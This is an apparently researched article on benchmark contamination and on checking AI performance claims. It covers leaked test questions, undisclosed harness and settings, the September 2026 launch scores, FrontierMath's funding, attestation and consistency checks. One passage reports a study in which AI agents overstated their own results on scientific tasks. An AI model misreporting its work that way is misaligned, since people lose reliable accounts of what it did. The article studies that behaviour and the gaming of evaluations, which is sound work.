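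The exposed models' scores jumped just after the leak, then fell to about the same level as the clean models' scores by the end of pre-training. The researchers then trained both versions further on clean practice questions, using either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The exposed models pulled ahead again, by more than 2 points in nearly every case and by up to 4. A check made only at the end of pre-training would therefore have missed the advantage that appeared later.

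After fine-tuning, the exposed models did better only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on two others, GSMPlus and HumanEval, which Kocyigit and Yildirim take as a sign of more general learning. HumanEval is better evidence of this than GSMPlus, because GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions and memory could explain some of the gain on it.

These differences are small compared with the noise. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the gap between two scores near 50% has a margin of error of almost 4 points either way. Most of the gaps were in the same direction, which is more convincing than any single gap, but the margin doesn't include variation between training runs. The largest model had only 4 billion parameters.

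Further training doesn't always restore the effect of a leak. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the training questions of the MATH benchmark helped models predict the test solutions when the pre-training data included fewer than 10 copies of the test. At 10 copies it made no difference, and with more it made the predictions worse. As in the other study, additional pre-training on fresh data reduced the effect of the leak.

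Later training also affects detection. Lau and colleagues found that, for all but one model, their method worked about as well after fine-tuning as before. But *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can weaken the signals most detectors use while the inflated scores remain. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods based on probabilities do little better than chance if the leak happens during reinforcement learning itself.

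### Why exposure doesn't give the size of the inflation

Suppose an auditor has proved that a model saw some of the test questions. The amount by which this raised its score is

inflation = s × (a₁ − a₀)

Here *s* is the share of questions that leaked, a₁ is the model's accuracy on those questions, and a₀ is the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak. When 20% of the questions leaked and the model gets 95% of those right, the leak inflates its score by 10 points if it would otherwise have got 45% of them right, but by only 1 point if it would have got 90% right. Detection methods can give some information about *s*, but they don't reveal a₀.

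A smaller p-value doesn't necessarily mean a larger inflation, because longer benchmarks provide more evidence. In the watermarking experiment, eight copies raised scores by about 10 points on all three benchmarks, but the p-value was 3 × 10⁻⁵ on ARC-Challenge and below 10⁻¹² on the much longer set of MMLU questions. Within a single benchmark, p-values and inflation did move together. Sander and colleagues found p-values of around 10⁻⁵ for three sizes of model that had each gained about 6 points on the MMLU questions. An auditor could use such results to estimate the inflation in models trained the same way, but outsiders rarely know how a commercial model was trained. Without that knowledge, estimating a₀, the score without the leak, takes new questions of equal difficulty or a second copy of the model trained without the leak, and usually only the developer can afford to train that copy.

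## Checking performance claims that outsiders cannot reproduce

Usually only the developer can measure how much a leak raised a score, and often only the developer knows how it ran the test. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe finding two SWE-bench Verified scores, about 10 points apart, for nominally the same model. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's files, they still couldn't decide which score to cite. The two reports had used different harnesses, and it was no longer easy to tell which version of the official harness had produced the score.

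A performance claim is unverifiable if it leaves out something a reader needs in order to repeat the measurement or compare it with another. The claim may still be true. These are the facts a reader needs:

- **Model version**, with the date of the test, because companies sometimes point an existing model name at a newer model without saying so.
- **Harness**, including its version and the software environment in which the agent worked.
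- **Prompts**, including any standing instructions.
- **Tools**, such as web search or a code interpreter.
- **Number of attempts** at each task, and whether the score is an average or counts the best attempt.
- **Computing effort**, such as the reasoning setting and any limit on time or tokens.
- **Grader**, with its version.
- **Excluded items**, meaning tasks that the tester left out, and why.
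- **Unreported runs**, meaning other versions or settings that the developer tried.

### The launches of September 2026

In the first days of September 2026, four companies released new models and published scores on DeepSWE, the benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, collected them:

| Model | DeepSWE score at launch |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4% |
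| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4% |

These figures come from separate experiments, although they look like a ranking. Developers typically tested their own model and took rivals' scores from public leaderboards or from one another's announcements. Marie sees nothing wrong with reusing a score if the conditions match. But a developer might tune the setup for its own model and use older or less favourable results for its rivals. Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for an earlier model, describes one way to limit this risk. For most benchmarks, Meta used the higher of two scores, the one the rival reported and the one Meta got when it tried to reproduce that result.

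TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4% on DeepSWE at a "max" reasoning setting that customers couldn't use, because Meta was holding it back for more safety testing. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave the best available setting 61 on its overall index, level with OpenAI's previous model and 5 points behind Fable 5.1. Meta ran DeepSWE with mini-SWE-agent, the simple harness that the benchmark's public leaderboard uses for every model. But Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) reports that Meta gave no margin of error and that the leaderboard didn't yet list the result two days after the launch. The first version of Tenten's article mistook Meta's own test for a third party's.

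The missing margin of error matters because the leading scores are close. According to Epoch AI, the public leaderboard runs each model through all the tasks four times. *MiniMax-M3 on DeepSWE* lists the leaderboard's 95% intervals, which are 4 or 5 points either way for models scoring between 54% and 70%. A difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3 points. If the launch scores were about as noisy, the order of the top three could easily be due to chance. Fable 5.1's deficit of 6 to 8 points is harder to attribute to chance, though differences in setup could explain it.

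OpenAI disclosed more than many developers do. Its launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, can be compared with the list above:

| Fact | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Model version | Tests ran in a research environment or through the API, which can differ slightly from ChatGPT |
| Harness | Its own for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark; none named for DeepSWE |
| Prompts | The full added instructions for one coding benchmark, FrontierCode |
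| Tools | Stated for some benchmarks |
| Number of attempts | Stated for SRE-Bench: 88.0% with one attempt, 99.2% within four |
| Computing effort | The highest score at any setting, usually without naming the setting |
| Grader | GPT-5.4 for a health benchmark |
| Excluded items | Computer-use tasks that need internet access |
| Unreported runs | No count |

OpenAI says openly that it took the highest score at any setting, but this is still selective reporting. Suppose six settings are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The highest of the six scores will then be about 2.5 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between the top three models on DeepSWE. The launch tables also include several internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't run.

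Footnotes can settle some disputes over scores. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's table, 68.3% in Meta's and 70.2% in OpenAI's. OpenAI says in a footnote that it used the official settings on a subset of the tasks, whereas Anthropic had modified some tasks and the grading. That probably accounts for much of the difference between OpenAI's figure and Anthropic's.

On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, the scores differ far more. Marie notes that Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Opus 5 leads in both tables, so a reader would get the same answer from each about which model is better, but different answers about how much of the work a model can do.

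### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules by playing. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, tested GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, using tasks that it doesn't publish. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model remembers only the notes it chooses to keep. The "Provider Adapter" harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores:

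| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort shifted the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness and by about 3 points in the other. Readers can therefore learn little about this model from a score reported without its harness and effort setting.

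OpenAI had argued for the richer harness before GPT-6 Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised the model's score on the public tasks from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI also says it trains its models with these settings and uses them in its products.

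The score from the standard harness lets people compare models under equal conditions, and the other score measures what customers can get from a model with its developer's own features. ARC Prize now publishes both, clearly labelled.

OpenAI's launch table combines the effect of the new model with the effect of a different harness. It compares GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% in the richer harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard one, the low score that had puzzled OpenAI's researchers in July before they changed the settings. With both models in the standard harness, the comparison would be 62.7% with 7.8%. The improvement is still large, at about 55 points, but the change of harness accounts for about 37 points of the advertised gap.

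### How often reports leave these facts out

Researchers who have measured disclosure have mostly found it poor. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 50,461 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic fact needed to reproduce them. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, both the developer and a third party had reported a result. The third parties supplied 16.6% of the required facts on average, and the developers supplied 0.0%. For 98.2% of all combinations, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had no second measurement to compare it with.

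Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older, simpler ones on how fully they disclosed five kinds of information, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the others 0.66. None of the agent papers reported what its tests cost to run or identified the exact software environment. One person did all the scoring, and some decisions were debatable. For instance, the original SWE-bench paper got 0 for its harness because it tested models directly, without an agent. Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress that full disclosure wouldn't make a result correct.

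An omitted detail can hide a real difference between models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three safety reports from spring 2025 against a published reporting standard. One of the reports gave OpenAI's o1 and o3 the same score, 59%, on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct option per question. When the test's makers required models to select every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. None of the three reports fully described how the developer had prompted and equipped its model.

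Language models can help to find unsupported claims, but they disagree about what counts. For *The novelty exposed* (2026), two models read 40 technical reports on open models and listed every claim of a new design or training method, and a third model settled the differences. The final list had 73 claims, of which the reports had tested 19 with a controlled comparison. For the 51 claims that both models had listed, the researchers measured agreement on how well each one had been tested:

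κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The result was 0.67, which is fairly good. However, another 53 claims appeared on only one model's list, so the two lists overlapped on only about half of the claims.

*K-Bench* (2026) used three language models to judge whether agents had overstated their results in 1,602 runs on scientific tasks. At least one judge flagged 54.4% of the runs, and all three flagged 12.9%. On average, a judge flagged 31.4%. If the judges had flagged runs independently at that rate, all three would have agreed on only about 3%, so they were responding to something in common. But the estimated share of runs with overclaiming depends heavily on how many judges have to agree. All three judges can also make the same mistake, so a person still needs to check the runs they flag.

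### Re-runs and transcripts

The most direct check is to repeat the test. DeepSWE makes this fairly easy because Harbor, a framework for testing agents, lists the commands for running a model on the tasks with mini-SWE-agent. An independent tester used that harness to run the Chinese model MiniMax-M3 and reported a score of 13.3%. The tester labelled the result as separate from the official leaderboard and explained the limits of comparing them.

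A successful re-run shows that the stated setup produces roughly the stated score. It doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will produce them again. A failed re-run is harder to interpret, since the outsider may have missed a setting or the company may have updated the model. Outsiders can't repeat some claims at all. Google says in its *Gemini 3.5 Flash model evaluation* (2026) that it averaged its SWE-bench Pro scores over five runs, which is good practice, but it used an internal version of its harness.

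Cost is another obstacle to reproducing results. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, or about $360,000 in total. Few outsiders could afford that for one model on one benchmark.

Transcripts, the full records of what a model read, wrote and did, let outsiders check a score without paying to run the model. They can show that an agent copied an existing fix, as they did in Cursor's audit of SWE-bench Pro. They can also expose ordinary mistakes. *Compared to What?* (2026), a benchmark for the security of AI-written code, released its prompts, raw outputs and analysis programs, and an independent researcher used them to find an error in its description of its dataset. Nobody could have found the error from the summary tables alone, because they were correct.

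A developer can choose which transcripts to publish, and outsiders can't tell whether it left out a worse run. Developers may also withhold the model's reasoning. Publishing transcripts of a private test reveals its questions, which ruins the test for later models.

### Private tests and the FrontierMath case

A third party can instead write its own test and keep it secret. For its *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), Specific Labs licensed private code from companies and tested eight combinations of model and harness on ten tasks, with 640 attempts in all. Fable 5.1 came first with 38.8%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, although Fable 5.1 had the lowest of the four launch scores on DeepSWE.

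That result is too uncertain to overturn the other ranking. If the attempts were divided evenly, each combination had 80. The standard error of a score of 38.8% would be about 5 points if all ten tasks were equally hard for the model, and about 15 points if it always solved some tasks and never solved the others. Testing the combinations on the same tasks makes comparisons less noisy than these figures suggest, but ten tasks are still very few.

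Private tests make it much harder for a developer to train on the questions, and they may also change what developers choose to work on. But outsiders have to trust the tester. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, is an example of how that trust can be damaged.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but the contract barred Epoch from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission, which Epoch received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model, which set a record on the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known that an AI company was the sponsor.

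After complaints, Epoch AI published the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, which Epoch was still completing. OpenAI would receive the statements of those 50 problems but not their solutions. Epoch was free to test any model and publish the results.

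In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu accepted that Epoch should have insisted on being open with contributors. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

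Outsiders couldn't check whether OpenAI trained on the problems. Access alone doesn't show that it did, and nothing in these accounts suggests that it did. A verbal promise leaves no evidence, and a large company can train on a file by accident. A promise not to train on the problems also doesn't clearly forbid using them to choose between versions of a model, which can inflate a score.

The holdout set was a sensible but imprecise remedy. If a model solves about half of the problems, the difference between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 has a standard error of nearly 8 percentage points, so only inflation of about 15 points or more would stand out clearly. The comparison also requires the two sets to be equally hard.

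OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark, and Epoch AI now states this prominently. Later results on Tier 4, the hardest part, make that access look less important. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%), and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solved 36 (87.8%) without such access. Secrecy also kept most outsiders from checking the problems for errors. In June 2026, Epoch released an update that corrected errors in 42% of the problems.

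### Attestation and cryptographic proof

Attestation offers a way to prove how a score was calculated while keeping both the model and the test secret. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change, as *AI Identity* (2026) explains. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that works in four steps:

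1. The sealed environment starts, and the hardware signs a record of exactly which software it has loaded.
2. The developer and the auditor check that record, then send in the model and the test, both encrypted so that only the sealed environment can read them.
3. The environment runs the test and calculates the result.
4. It publishes a signed statement that links the result to hashes of the model, the test program and the questions. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

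A customer can later use the hardware to confirm that a reply comes from the model that was tested. This would have been useful for Llama 4 Maverick, where the version on the leaderboard differed from the one people could download.

The prototype ran a compressed copy of the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 at under 2 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but their own prices, $5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, give a factor of 48. The lower figure leaves out the cost of the sealed environment. The researchers expect newer processors with built-in support could reduce the factor to about 5. Models too large for a single processor remain a difficulty.

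Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have found ways to attack such hardware. Cryptographic proofs remove the need for that trust by letting anyone verify mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output. However, these proofs are orders of magnitude slower still.

Neither method shows that the model wasn't trained on the test questions. If it was, the hardware will still certify the inflated score. A developer could also test 27 versions in private and have only the best one certified. Timing can help with the first problem. If the developer publishes the hash of its finished model in March and the evaluator writes the questions in April, an attested run shows that the model is older than the questions, although it could still have been trained on similar ones.

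### Consistency with a model's other scores

Outsiders with no access at all can check whether a claim fits the rest of a model's record. Benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, largely because they reflect a common capability factor. An analyst can therefore use other models' results to predict what a new model should score. Suppose its scores on other tests predict 62 on a coding benchmark, with a standard error of 4, and the developer claims 78:

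(78 − 62) / 4 = 4 standard errors

If errors are normally distributed, chance would produce a gap this large in the developer's favour about once in 30,000 comparisons. Checking 100 models on 20 benchmarks involves 2,000 comparisons, so there is about a 6% chance of finding at least one such gap by luck. Large errors may also be more common than under a normal distribution. The standard error has to include the noise in the claimed score. If the 4-point standard error covers only the prediction, and the test itself has a standard error of 3 points, the combined standard error is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points and the gap shrinks to 3.2 standard errors.

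Even a gap too large for chance can have several causes, including gaming and specialisation. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering on Epoch's index, so a forecast of its coding ability from its mathematics score alone would be too high. Because each figure combines several benchmarks, a real difference in skill is a more likely explanation than gaming of one test.

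The harness may also explain an unexpected score. OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 because it seemed implausibly low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics, and the main cause turned out to be the harness settings.

More tests can separate these explanations. A specialised model should do equally well on new coding questions, while a model that has memorised the benchmark should do worse. If the gap disappears when everyone uses the same harness, the harness caused it. Comparing the claim with the prediction will not catch a developer that games every benchmark, because the gaming raises both.

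### "No leaderboard without an audit trail"

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would report how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the benchmark's makers did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. It would also give a separate score for any tasks that are sounder than the rest. Ganhotra wants the same for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test without giving rivals' scores or saying how it had checked the tasks.

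This trail mostly concerns the benchmark. It would reveal faulty tests, but it wouldn't have prevented the confusion over DeepSWE or ARC-AGI-3, which came from how developers ran the tests. A complete trail would also need the nine facts listed at the start.

Developers can publish most of those facts with little effort, because they already know their own harness, prompts and settings. Leaderboards could reasonably refuse to list a score published without them. Some audit results would also take little effort to publish. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro but not its verdict on each task, so others can't calculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

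Reviewing hundreds of tasks by hand and repeating long agent runs are expensive. If every small academic benchmark required both, many would never appear, and large companies would have even more influence over which tests people use. It makes more sense to require full audits only for the few benchmarks that feature in major launches and purchasing decisions, and to have those who profit from the scores pay for them. The FrontierMath case suggests that who is paying and what access they have to the test should be public from the start.

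Secrecy is a stronger objection, since publishing every question and transcript would make a private test useless. Some material is also confidential or dangerous, such as a company's code or questions about biological weapons. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish a single example question, which gives readers a much better idea of the test and leaks very little. When developers withhold details for security reasons, the standard they used allows confirmation from a third party instead. A benchmark's operator could likewise show all the transcripts to an independent auditor while the test is in use and publish them after retiring it.

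Unreported runs are the hardest item to audit. The *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) standard asks developers to confirm whether the published score is the highest they obtained under any condition. On a public benchmark, readers have to trust the answer, because developers can run the test privately as often as they like. The operator of a private test, however, sees every submission and could publish how many versions each developer tried.
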